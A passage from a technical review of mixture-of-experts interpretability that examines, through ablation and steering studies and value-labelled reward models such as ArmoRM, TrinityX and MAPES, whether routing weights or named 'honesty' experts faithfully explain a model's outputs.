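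A developer who wanted to defend the label would have to show several things:

- The expert responds to honesty in particular. The test prompts should set honesty against kindness while keeping the subject, the emotional tone and words like "frankly" the same.
- The label predicts when the expert runs on ordinary text, in which honesty is rarely at stake, and not only in the passages where the expert contributes most.
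- It also holds for the model's own answers, and for the same opinion in different styles.
- Other experts at the layer, and an untrained expert, don't fit the label equally well.
- The label still fits after any further training.

An expert could pass all these tests and still not make answers more honest. For example, it might run whenever the model delivers bad news because it supplies the polite phrases that soften the news. To find out whether the expert makes answers more honest, the developer would have to remove it and see how the answers change.

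## Does removing the experts with the highest weights change the output?

In large MoE models, removing the expert with the highest weight at a single token usually changes the prediction very little. Some removals have large effects, but routing weights are poor predictors of which ones.

### Removing one expert at one token

Engmann and colleagues carried out the most direct test, on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Developers who want to shrink an MoE model often use simple statistics to decide which experts to delete. Engmann and colleagues checked whether four of these statistics identify the experts that matter at a particular token:

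- how often the router selects the expert
- the average size of the expert's output
- its average routing weight when selected
- how much its activations vary

They computed the statistics over a collection of Wikipedia text. For each statistic, they tested 200 token positions at each of five layers per model. At each position, they ranked the active experts by that statistic, set the highest-ranked expert's output to zero, and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. If a statistic identifies important experts, removing the highest-ranked one should usually raise the loss more than removing the lowest-ranked one.

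None of the 60 comparisons, which covered four statistics, five layers and three models, was statistically significant. Significance required two methods to agree after a correction for the number of comparisons. The effects were also small, with Cohen's d (the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences) below 0.23 in every comparison.

These statistics are averages over many texts, but a routing log records the weight at each token. Engmann and colleagues therefore repeated the test using each token's own weights. They found a significant effect in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013) but in none of the other 14 layers they tested. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.231 would mean that removing the expert with the highest weight did more damage than removing the one with the lowest weight at about 59% of tokens, compared with 50%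 by chance.

The contrast between averages and token weights is not clear-cut. The largest effect among the 60 comparisons was 0.222, almost the same as the effect in OLMoE's last layer. Engmann and colleagues discounted it because their second statistical method gave a weaker result (p = 0.036). But that method also gave a weaker result for OLMoE's last layer, where the p-value of 0.019 misses the corrected threshold of 0.01.

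A non-significant result also doesn't rule out an effect, because with 200 tokens each value of d is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. Ranking experts by the token's own weight gave a positive d at 13 of 15 layers, with an average of about 0.08. Ranking them by average output size gave a positive d at 14 layers (average about 0.06), and ranking them by average routing weight did so at only 8 (average about 0.01). The weights in a log therefore probably carry some information about which expert mattered, but far too little to identify that expert in a particular answer.

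Routing weights predict how far an expert moves the residual stream better than they predict its importance for the output. Across the 60 routed experts at each tested layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the rank correlation between routing weight and distance moved was 0.56 to 0.74. But that distance was only loosely related to the expert's importance for the output, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.39. Much of what an expert adds to the residual stream apparently has little effect on the word the model picks.

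### Why the model tolerates removal

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from OLMoE, starting with the highest weight. Removing seven of the eight that run at a layer leaves only the one with the lowest weight. The average increases in loss, in nats, were:

| Layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
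| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Of the five layers tested between 0 and 9, the loss increased most at layer 9, by 0.083 nats. This means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by only about 8%.

One reason is that the token keeps everything attention and earlier layers have already added to the residual stream. OLMoE's early experts also add very little. Removing one moved the residual stream by an average of 0.004 at the first layer, compared with 0.170 at the last. Six more layers follow layer 9 and can supply whatever is missing, but layer 15 is the last. The lack of later layers can't fully explain why the weights predicted damage in OLMoE's last layer, though, because in Qwen1.5-MoE they predicted it no better in the last layer than in the middle ones.

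Experts at the same layer may also be partly interchangeable. *UniPool* (2026) replaced the router with random assignment at one layer in the deeper half of a model. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Only one layer was changed at a time, so the other layers could still compensate.

*HDA-MoE* (2026) tests replacing a selected expert with one that narrowly missed selection, using the replacement's own router weight. When the replaced expert wasn't the top-ranked one, the layer's new output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original. Replacing the top-ranked expert changed the output more. The highest weight therefore indicates which expert matters most to the layer's output, though partly because that expert's output is multiplied by the largest weight.

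Redundancy makes it hard to divide credit between experts. Suppose eight experts ran on the token where the business-plan answer says "lose", and the model would still have written "lose" with any seven of them removed. The eight logged weights look like shares of responsibility, but the word didn't depend on any particular expert.

The effects at some positions are also much larger than the averages. With seven experts removed, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 nats at every layer. But at 5% of positions, removing seven experts from the last layer raised the loss by at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a fourteenth or less. In the earlier layers, the corresponding increase was as high as 0.7 nats, enough to halve the probability. An answer's verdict may depend on one or two words, which could be at these sensitive positions.

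### Experts the model can't do without

Removing a few particular experts can make a model much less accurate. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's average score on nine tests fell from 70.2 to 55.0, and its score on school maths problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4. Removing randomly chosen experts made almost no difference.

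Su and colleagues found these "super experts" by looking for extreme values in the experts' outputs, not by using routing weights. The highest values from the three experts were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeded 64. These outputs help to create attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention in later layers. Removing the outputs badly disrupts the model's attention.

A large effect can therefore be as misleading as a small one. If removing a super expert stopped the model from giving blunt verdicts, a tester might mistake it for the honesty expert, even though the removal would also harm the model's arithmetic. To attribute honesty to an expert, the tester has to show selectivity, meaning that removing the expert affects honesty and leaves other abilities mostly intact.

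Research on pruning (permanently deleting experts to shrink a model) seems to conflict with the single-token results. *FN-Prune* (2026) reports that, for moderate pruning, how often an expert runs is a good enough predictor of the damage from deleting it. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) also reports that frequency and average routing score are effective guides. *KEEP* (2026) calls frequency and router weights bad indicators on their own, and prefers the score proposed in *REAP the Experts* (2025). That score averages an expert's weighted length over only the tokens it runs on, so it doesn't penalise specialists that rarely run.

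How often an expert runs could help decide which experts to prune, yet fail to show which one matters most at a single token. An expert that runs on 30% of tokens has ten times as many chances to affect the output as one that runs on 3%, so deleting it will probably do more damage overall. Engmann and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing only experts that were running on the same token. An overseer who wants to explain one answer also starts from the experts that ran.

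Engmann and colleagues suggest that pruning by these statistics succeeds because the experts are so redundant that almost any choice of them would do. That is plausible for light pruning but not for heavier pruning. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes removing 25% of the neurons inside the experts at every layer. Removing neurons at random reduced Qwen3's scores on two programming tests and a maths test to below 1%, while removing the neurons ranked least important left the scores between about 81% and 95%.

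Removing the 10% of neurons that ranked highest for code or mathematics reduced performance in that field to almost nothing, while removing a random 10% reduced it by at most 16 points. A skill can evidently depend on neurons spread over many experts. If honesty works the same way, testing one expert at a time could miss that dependence.

### Testing groups of experts

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, by Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, tests whether groups of experts perform separate functions in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. Each layer selects eight of 128 experts and also runs a shared one.

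They recorded which experts the router used for six kinds of text: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. For each kind, they picked the 16 experts that the router used most heavily compared with other text, and called these a family. They pre-registered the six families and their expected roles before removing any experts.

They then blocked one family at a time and let the next-ranked experts run instead. A family had to pass two tests to count as a module:

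- Blocking it must harm its own kind of text more than blocking 16 random experts does. They set this bar at two standard deviations above the average of about ten random draws.
- The harm to any other language, or to any other skill for the non-language families, must be at most a third of the harm to its own kind.

The table gives the increase in loss in nats. For the languages, the text came from Wikipedia articles that the researchers hadn't used to choose the families.

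| Family | Increase on its own text | Bar set by random experts | Largest increase elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable |

On these figures, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass both tests. Spanish meets the one-third rule by only 0.002 nats, and code misses it by 0.009. Salomone and colleagues applied a stricter version that allows for sampling error, and only Arabic passed. Blocking the Arabic family increased perplexity on Arabic text about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49.

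The verdicts on the other families depended on how they measured the harm:

- *Spanish* looked selective on an earlier collection of passages. On the Wikipedia articles, blocking it also did substantial harm to Arabic, although the two families share only two of their 16 experts.
- *Mathematics* looked selective when they measured the probability of correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems itself, blocking the family cut its accuracy by 16 percentage points on a maths test and 11 on a general reasoning test. The maths test had only 25 questions, so 16 points is four questions.
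- *Code* had no effect on how many of 60 programming problems the model solved. But blocking the family raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats and on maths problems by 0.62.

The researchers repeated the tests on a version of the model with more precise parameters. Arabic passed again, while Spanish now failed even the lenient version of the one-third rule. In this version too, how heavily the router used an expert was a poor guide to that expert's importance. Blocking up to 32 of the experts that the router used most widely lowered the general reasoning score by only about 11 points, roughly as much as blocking the 16 mathematics experts.

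Command A+ may still have modules that this experiment missed. Each family appears to be 16 expert numbers, which the researchers blocked at every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next, so the experiment could easily miss a module whose experts have different numbers at each layer. The researchers also applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks, and found the same separation. However, that comparison was about which experts the router used, so it doesn't show that the removal test can detect a module.

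Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, which makes it easy for a router to separate. Honesty seems more like mathematics, because it draws on knowledge and reasoning that the model also uses for other things. The study didn't test any families for safety-related behaviour. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that in two of the three models tested, the experts singled out by routing statistics were not a reliable guide to what changed refusal behaviour.

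### Experiments in which one expert matters

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak report much larger effects from single experts. Their model has eight layers with 1,024 very simple experts each. They gave it the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and, one layer at a time, removed the expert with the highest weight. Removing the one at layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%.

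They also steered the router towards an expert they chose. Steering towards an expert for words about time raised the total probability of such words from 17% to 49%. In another test, they replaced the vector that a geography expert adds to the residual stream. The probability of geographical words fell by 46% on prompts about places and didn't change on control prompts.

Blocking randomly chosen experts, as a comparison, had no effect. This control is weaker than it seems because the model runs only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a randomly chosen expert would almost never have been running. Blocking a random expert from among those that were running would be a fairer comparison.

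Removing one expert mattered much more here than in the tests by Engmann and colleagues, probably partly because the experts are designed differently. An expert in the geometric model always adds the same vector, with varying strength, while one in OLMoE can add many different vectors, depending on the token. Size may also matter. The geometric model has about 80 million parameters, and OLMoE has nearly 90 times as many, which leaves more room for redundancy.

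The researchers also chose experts differently. Engmann and colleagues tested a sample of ordinary positions, whereas Ternovtsii and Bilak mostly tested experts with recognisable themes, on prompts related to those themes. Even then, blocking the experts for number words and linking words had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. The effect in the "brain" example was also particularly large.

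The two groups also measured different things. A change in the probability of "brain" may not affect the loss. If the actual next word was "illness" and removing the expert moved probability from "brain" to "heart", the loss would stay the same even though the model's prediction had changed.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found in *What MoE Routing Controls* that experts can influence topics in a large model as well. They identified the experts that most often handled Chinese words about religion in Qwen3-30B-A3B, then raised those experts' router scores at 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral English sentences. The probability of English religious words was 7.1 times as high as when they raised the scores of random experts. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model wasn't just repeating words.

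However, the probability of religious words was still only 0.8%. Words related to money were 3.6 times as probable as with random experts, but they made up only about 1% of the text, no more than with random experts. A change in format had a much stronger effect. When Athmaram and colleagues pushed a colon in program code towards the experts that handle colons in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output. They suggest that each digit makes the next one more likely, while a single religious word doesn't have the same effect.

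They also varied the weights of the promoted experts. With a weight of 0.42, roughly normal for a top-ranked expert, the religion experts made religious words about 3.5 times as likely as in the unmodified model. With a weight of 0.125, the religion experts had no clear effect. Random experts didn't make religious words more likely at any weight tested. The weight therefore affects how strongly an expert changes the output, but the direction of the change depends on the expert, as the formula for an MoE layer would lead us to expect.

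Suppressing larger groups of experts can change whole answers. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) labelled each step in models' written reasoning by type, such as planning, reflection or calculation, and identified the experts that ran more often on each type. Suppressing planning experts, sometimes together with others, shortened answers by a median of 30.4% across four models and four tests, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing random groups of the same size usually made answers longer.

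But the labels didn't reliably predict these effects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing reflection experts made answers 5% longer, even though they seem like the obvious experts to suppress if a model checks its answer too many times. Suppressing planning experts made answers 22% shorter. The models still planned, but they wrote more plans to finish and fewer plans to check the answer again. Similarly, removing experts that often run during frank answers might change something other than frankness.

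### How removal tests can mislead

Removing one expert at a time can make every expert look unimportant, even if the answer depended heavily on them together. Suppose a model has a 95% probability of giving a blunt verdict on the business plan. Removing either of two experts lowers the probability to 90%, but removing both lowers it to 20%. Mueller expects tests of single components to miss many causes in this way.

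Mueller therefore recommends testing combinations of components. He also suggests activating components that are normally inactive, as well as removing active ones. Testing every combination isn't practical, because eight active experts at one layer already give 255 possible sets to remove, and OLMoE has 16 layers. Mueller suggests searching for important combinations step by step, which is faster but may miss some.

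Backup components cause a similar problem because they take over only after the removal. The test then measures how well the model performs without the expert, which may be very different from how much the expert contributed to the original answer. In the Command A+ experiment, the router automatically selected the next-ranked expert as a backup.

Removal can also make an expert look more important than it is. Setting an expert's output to zero may disrupt later layers simply because that state never occurred in training. Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider zeroing a component principled unless zero is its normal value. The result also depends on how the remaining weights are treated. Cheng and colleagues explain that using a different rule from the one used in training changes the scale of the experts' combined output.

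A common alternative is to replace a component's output with its average, but the average may be unnatural too. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a value they never take. Similarly, an expert that pushes some answers towards bluntness and others towards softness could have an average output that does neither.

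Average loss is also a poor measure of how much the content of an answer changes. When Su and colleagues removed ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18, which means loss rose by 0.44 nats. The model's average score on difficult reasoning tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8. Removing three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised loss by 1.93 nats, more than four times as much, yet the model kept most of its average score on easier tests.

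For a value, the relevant change may be even smaller. If removing an expert turns "lose money" into "make money" in a 300-token answer, the loss might rise by 3 nats at one token and nowhere else. The average loss would rise by only 0.01 nats per token, although the verdict has reversed. But a change from "lose money" to "make a loss" could raise the loss at several tokens without affecting the verdict. A test for honesty therefore has to compare the meanings of the answers.

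Even a clear effect on the right feature doesn't show that an expert was necessary for a particular answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention can change behaviour on average even if the model normally produces that behaviour in another way. Steering a model towards an "honesty" expert might make its answers blunter, but a blunt answer it gave without steering might not have depended on that expert. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models and found that readers could take roughly half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported.

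An intervention can also change a model's judgement without passing on the information that seems to explain the change. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tested nine MoE models on judging whether steps in written solutions were correct. The router scores carried information about whether a step was correct in all eight models that were probed. When the router scores at every layer were replaced with those from a solution with the opposite label, all nine models' judgements shifted towards that label. This seems to show that the router passes information about correctness to the final judgement.

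To check, Du and colleagues kept the solution the same and copied in router scores from a correct step and then from an incorrect one. In eight of the nine models, they found no reliable difference between the two. Copying the residual stream at a single layer did make a difference in eight models, so the method could detect when such information was transferred. The original shift could have come from a loss of confidence. If a model confidently accepts correct steps and rejects incorrect ones, anything that makes it less certain will move both judgements towards the opposite answer.

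The same check would work for the business plan. A tester could rerun the answer with router scores from a frank response, then with scores from a flattering one. If both make the verdict equally soft, changing the routing disturbed the answer, but the test gives no evidence that the routing carries frankness.

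## Do routing weights explain more when each expert is assigned a named value?

Routing weights are easier to interpret when a developer gives each expert a named value before training it. But the name only records what the developer wanted the expert to learn, and the expert may have learned something else.

There is a good case for using routing weights as an explanation when each expert is assigned a named value. A developer who trains an expert on honest answers labels it in advance, so nobody has to guess the label afterwards and anyone can test the expert against it. The label also stays the same across training runs, and there may be only three or four experts to track.

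### Named scores in a reward model

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced this idea to reward modelling. They wanted developers to be able to see, for instance, that a response owed 40% of its score to helpfulness and 60% to its length. Their model, ArmoRM, gives each response 19 scores, including honesty, truthfulness, safety, verbosity and code complexity. (Some later reward models, such as the one in *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026), have experts that get descriptions only after training.)

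ArmoRM starts from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, which stays fixed. This model turns the prompt and response into a single vector. Each of the 19 "experts" is a score computed as a different weighted sum of that vector's numbers, rather than a separate network. Wang and colleagues fitted the sums to ratings from existing datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A small gating network then reads the prompt, but not the response, and produces 19 positive weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained it on pairs of responses so that the preferred one would get the higher total:

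total = Σ g_i(prompt) × r_i(prompt, response)

The total is a plain sum, so anyone with a log of both the weights and the scores can calculate how much each score added and what would have changed if honesty had less weight.

The weights alone still don't explain why one response ranked above another. Both responses to a prompt get the same weights, so the ranking depends on how their scores differ. Suppose two drafts both tell a user that their business plan will lose money, and both get 0.9 for honesty. One gets 0.9 for kindness and the other gets 0.3. With weights of 0.8 on honesty and 0.2 on kindness, the kinder draft scores 0.12 higher, and the whole difference comes from kindness.

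The names also need checking. ArmoRM's honesty score predicts the ratings GPT-4 gave in the UltraFeedback dataset, so a high score means GPT-4 would probably have rated the response as honest. One of the two helpfulness scores also predicts UltraFeedback ratings, while the other predicts the ratings of 200 human annotators who followed different instructions.

RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, the model's documentation, includes an example that shows how misleading a name can be. The prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the response is a list of words. The three largest coefficients were:

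| Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction following | 0.079 |

Neither the question nor the answer involves code. The ratings for code complexity came from a dataset of programming tasks, so the training didn't define what this score means for a list of synonyms. The score may still have helped the gate predict which responses people prefer, which is all the gate was trained to do. The coefficient correctly describes the calculation, but anyone who took the score's name literally would conclude that ArmoRM scored the answer mainly on its code.

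### Scores that overlap

The negative coefficient in the table comes from a correction for length. Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so the model would have favoured long responses. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted r_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity across UltraFeedback. The gate can't produce a negative weight, but these subtractions can add up to a negative coefficient for verbosity, which a log of the gate's output alone wouldn't show.

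The correction also makes the weight on honesty favor shorter responses, even when they are no more honest. Suppose λ for honesty is 0.5, and two responses both score 0.8 for honesty. If one scores 0.2 for verbosity and the other 0.8, their adjusted honesty scores are 0.7 and 0.4.

Scores can also overlap. Wang and colleagues kept some very similar scores separate because different judges had rated them, such as the two for helpfulness, or "correctness" and "truthfulness". If honesty and truthfulness always had the same score, weights of 0.4 and 0 would give every response the same total as weights of 0 and 0.4. The logged weight on honesty could then be zero in one version of the model and 0.4 in another, even though both versions would rank all responses identically. Real scores are not perfect duplicates, but the more similar they are, the less meaningful the division of weight between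 them is. Reporting their combined contribution would be safer.

ArmoRM also has no single weight for honesty, because its gate sets new weights for each prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns that summarising the gate with any one direction would be misleading.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model based on Llama-3 8B. This shows that the design works well as a reward model, but RewardBench doesn't test whether the named scores correctly explain a choice.

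### Named experts inside a language model

In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) put named experts into the model that writes the answer. Their system, TrinityX, adds three adapters to a language model such as Llama-2 7B. They trained one on helpful answers to instructions, one on safe answers to risky questions, and one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

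At each feed-forward layer, a router gives the three experts probabilities π_i that add up to 1. But TrinityX doesn't multiply the experts' outputs by these probabilities alone. It also uses a separate task weight γ_i for each expert:

α_i = π_i × γ_i

The effective weight is α_i, so a log of π_i can misreport the mixture. For example:

| Expert | Router probability π | Task weight γ | Effective weight α | Share of total α |
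|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 31% |
| Helpful | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Harmless | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 13% |

The honest expert has the largest routing weight, but the helpful expert has the largest effective weight. The task weights (γ) stay fixed after training, so an overseer could record them once and use them to correct the log. Without them, the overseer could still compare the same expert across prompts, because doubling the honest expert's routing weight (π) also doubles its effective weight (α). Comparing different experts requires γ.

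Kashyap and colleagues don't make clear where the task weights come from. In one place, they define the weights by how similar each adapter is to a reference adapter. Elsewhere, they say the weights start at 1 and change during training according to each expert's loss. Neither method depends on whether a particular prompt calls for honesty.

The router's training also includes two penalties that affect π. One discourages abrupt changes in routing between steps. Kashyap and colleagues describe the other as encouraging diversity among the experts, but their formula adds the entropy of the probabilities to the loss, and minimising that would push the router towards a single expert. In either case, a high probability for honesty could partly result from the penalties.

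Even α covers only part of the calculation, because the layer adds the experts' output to the residual stream. Kashyap and colleagues say we can interpret the layer's result as a weighted combination of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, but this interpretation leaves out the residual stream. An answer might be honest because of what the original model had already learned.

Their later system, AlignX, separates the router from the mixture further. In *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026), a router again gives probabilities to the three experts, but the formula for the final output doesn't use them. It weights each expert by other numbers, which depend on how that expert's activations cluster and on a measure of their geometric complexity. The router's probabilities therefore don't show the shares of honesty, helpfulness and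 harmlessness in the output.

### Does the honest expert make answers honest?

Before combining the experts, Kashyap and colleagues tuned Llama-2 for each value separately and tested every version on all three values. They scored honesty by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| Llama-2 tuned for | Helpfulness: win rate | Harmlessness: unsafe answers | Honesty score |
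|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 88.98% | 33.33% | 40.65% |
| Harmlessness | 81.50% | 23.10% | 80.17% |
| Honesty | 85.51% | 2.13% | 63.01% |

The version tuned for honesty gave by far the fewest unsafe answers, and the version tuned for harmlessness had the highest honesty score. With three other base models (Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek), the version tuned for honesty was the best on all three measures. Tuning for honesty evidently affected much more than honesty. If an answer were safe and the logged weight on "honesty" were high, the label would not reflect that expert's most relevant effect.

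The label may also be too broad. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, not whether it will tell a user that a business plan is bad. An expert could learn to reject myths about vaccines and still flatter people about their work. It may not even reject the myths reliably. The TrinityX failures that Kashyap and colleagues list under "Honesty" include an answer that suggests a possible link between vaccines and autism, and another that tells someone who smells gas at home that it can usually wait until morning.

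Kashyap and colleagues found that different datasets activated the experts to different degrees, and that helpfulness produced the strongest activations. This is evidence of an association between prompt type and expert activation. Their ablations varied training losses, the adapters and the number of experts selected, but they didn't remove the honest expert to see whether answers became less honest. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating expert labels as tentative summaries and checking them with ablations and unfamiliar inputs. They were writing about labels that researchers add after training, but labels chosen beforehand need the same checks.

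### How a training example gets the label "honesty"

A label also depends on how the developer sorts the training data. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, trained separate adapters for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They used pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, where each response has a rating from 1 to 5 for each value. They assigned each pair to the value on which the preferred response's rating most exceeded the rejected response's.

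Suppose the preferred response to the business-plan question scores 3 points higher than the other on honesty and 1 point higher on everything else. The pair goes to the honesty adapter. If the preferred response instead leads by 2 points on honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, a fixed order breaks the tie and the pair goes to the helpfulness adapter. If the lead on helpfulness is only 1 point, the pair goes to the honesty adapter, even though the leads on honesty and truthfulness are still equal.

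A pair of responses is therefore labeled "honesty" when honesty is the largest rated difference between them, or ties for the largest and comes earlier in the order. A pair rated equally honest never reaches the honesty adapter, even if the prompt raises a question of honesty. The adapter can also learn from anything else that distinguishes the preferred responses, such as their tone.

Kim and Lee reduce this problem by giving more weight to pairs in which one value stands out. Relative to the size of its honesty lead, the pair with a 3-point lead for honesty and 1-point leads for the other three values counts three times as much as a pair with equal leads for all four. The sorting seems to help, since the average score of the final Qwen2.5-7B model fell from 49.0 to 45.3 when they assigned pairs to values at random. In tests on a smaller model, each adapter also did best on its own value.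 These results support the labels better than TrinityX's do.

The values still overlap. Kim and Lee calculated the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to improve each value. The directions for helpfulness and honesty had a cosine similarity of 0.61. All six pairs of values had positive similarities, so training for one value is likely to improve the others to some extent.

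They also averaged the parameters of the four adapters using different shares, without any further training. This isn't routing, but it tests whether a larger share for a named adapter produces more of the named value:

| Adapter with the largest share | Honesty score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (25% each) | 67.21 | 59.32 |
| Helpfulness (40%, others 20%) | 65.57 | 57.63 |
| Honesty (40%, others 20%) | 65.57 | 64.41 |
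| Truthfulness (40%, others 20%) | 65.57 | 61.02 |
| Instruction following (40%, others 20%) | 63.93 | 57.63 |

The honesty score was the same when the honesty adapter had a 40% share as when half of that share was moved to helpfulness or truthfulness. The helpfulness score was highest when honesty had its largest share, and tied for lowest when helpfulness had its largest share. The percentages are consistent with tests of about 60 questions each, so these differences come from only one to four answers. Even so, the scores give no sign that the honesty adapter's share controls how honest the model's responses are.

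The finished MAPES model has no routing weights to log, because no router selects among values when it answers a question. Kim and Lee merge the four adapters into one, parameter by parameter, and then train the result further. This extra training raised the honesty score from 52.46 to 72.13. The named values influenced how the model was made, but nobody can look up how much the honesty adapter contributed to one answer.

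The model's instructions include a target score for each value, so an overseer could still test its behaviour by lowering the target for honesty and seeing whether the verdict on the business plan softens. This would show how the answer depends on the instruction, although Kim and Lee caution that such instructions don't guarantee fine control over trade-offs between values.

### Experts with assigned roles

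Kim and colleagues directly tested whether assigning roles to experts makes explanations more faithful. Their models classify inputs that combine different kinds of data, or modalities. The inputs were app screenshots with layout diagrams, hospital records with several types of data, and film posters with plot summaries. Each modality has its own expert, which handles information found only in that modality. Another expert handles information that the modalities share, and another handles information that emerges only from combining them.

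Training enforces these roles. For example, Kim and colleagues train the text expert to give nearly the same output when they replace the film poster with random noise, but a different output when they replace the plot summary.

The explanations in this study rank parts of the input by how much they influenced the prediction. Kim and colleagues measured their faithfulness in two ways:

- *Comprehensiveness* is how far the prediction falls when the highest-ranked parts are removed. A large fall means that the model needed those parts.
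- *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when only those parts remain. A small fall means that they were nearly enough by themselves.

Suppose a model gives a film a 90% probability of being a comedy. If removing the highest-ranked words lowers this to 50%, comprehensiveness is 40 points. If keeping only those words gives 80%, sufficiency is 10 points. Kim and colleagues averaged the results for the top 5% to 25% of the input and reported the advantage over removing or keeping random parts, so higher is better for both measures.

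To reduce the overlap between experts with different roles, they added a penalty on similarity between the experts' internal vectors. They tried three versions, and all of them improved both measures on every dataset. The results for one version were:

| Task | Comprehensiveness, roles only | With less overlap | Sufficiency, roles only | With less overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App screens | 13.2 | 29.1 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
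| Hospital deaths | 3.3 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Film genres | 20.4 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

The improvements came with little loss of accuracy, partly because Kim and colleagues only considered penalty strengths that kept accuracy within two percentage points of the original on validation data. From those, they picked the one with the best comprehensiveness on the same data, which somewhat favours the new method. The results also varied between training runs, and the 29.1 for app screens has a standard deviation of 11.4 across three.

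Roles alone didn't help. On app screens, a model with neither roles nor the penalty had a comprehensiveness of 16.5 and a sufficiency of 13.5, both higher than with roles only. With the penalty but no roles, the scores were 17.5 and 10.0, respectively. Kim and colleagues saw the large improvement only when they used both roles and the penalty.

They also checked the routing weights on artificial data for which they knew which expert should handle each input. With four experts, equal weights would give the correct one 25%. In the model with roles only, the correct expert received between 16% and 31% of the weight, depending on the type of input, and averaged 24%. The penalty raised the average to 35%, so about two-thirds of the weight still went to experts with the wrong role. A developer who read these weights as a record of which kind of information mattered would often have been wrong,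 even though every expert had a clear name and a matching training objective.

These experiments used classification tasks without value-laden text, and the faithfulness scores apply to parts of the input, not routing weights. Values would probably be harder to separate than these roles. Kim and colleagues could test an expert's role by replacing a poster with noise, but no one can replace the honesty in a question about a business plan without changing the rest of the question.

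## Does training experts to differ make their routing weights faithful?

Training experts to differ makes their routing weights a much better indicator of what kind of prompt the model received, but the weights often still don't show which expert determined the outcome.

The models in the previous section had experts with names or roles assigned from the start. A reward model can instead learn its experts from people's choices between responses, with added training terms that encourage the experts to differ. Two 2026 studies, by largely the same researchers, tested how much the routing weights reveal in such a model.

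### How the experts learn to differ

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, started from an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters, which they kept fixed. On top of it they trained several experts, each of which scores a response, and a small router that reads only the prompt. The reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) r_k(x, y)

where r_k is expert k's score and π_k is its routing weight. The weights add up to 1. ArmoRM combines its named scores in much the same way, but here the training data contain only pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred, so nothing tells an expert what to look for.

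For each pair, an expert's score difference is

Δ_k = r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected)

The model converts this difference into a probability that the expert would pick the chosen response. Training raises the weighted average of these probabilities. This gives the experts little reason to specialise, so Wang and colleagues added three penalties to the objective, for a model with K experts:
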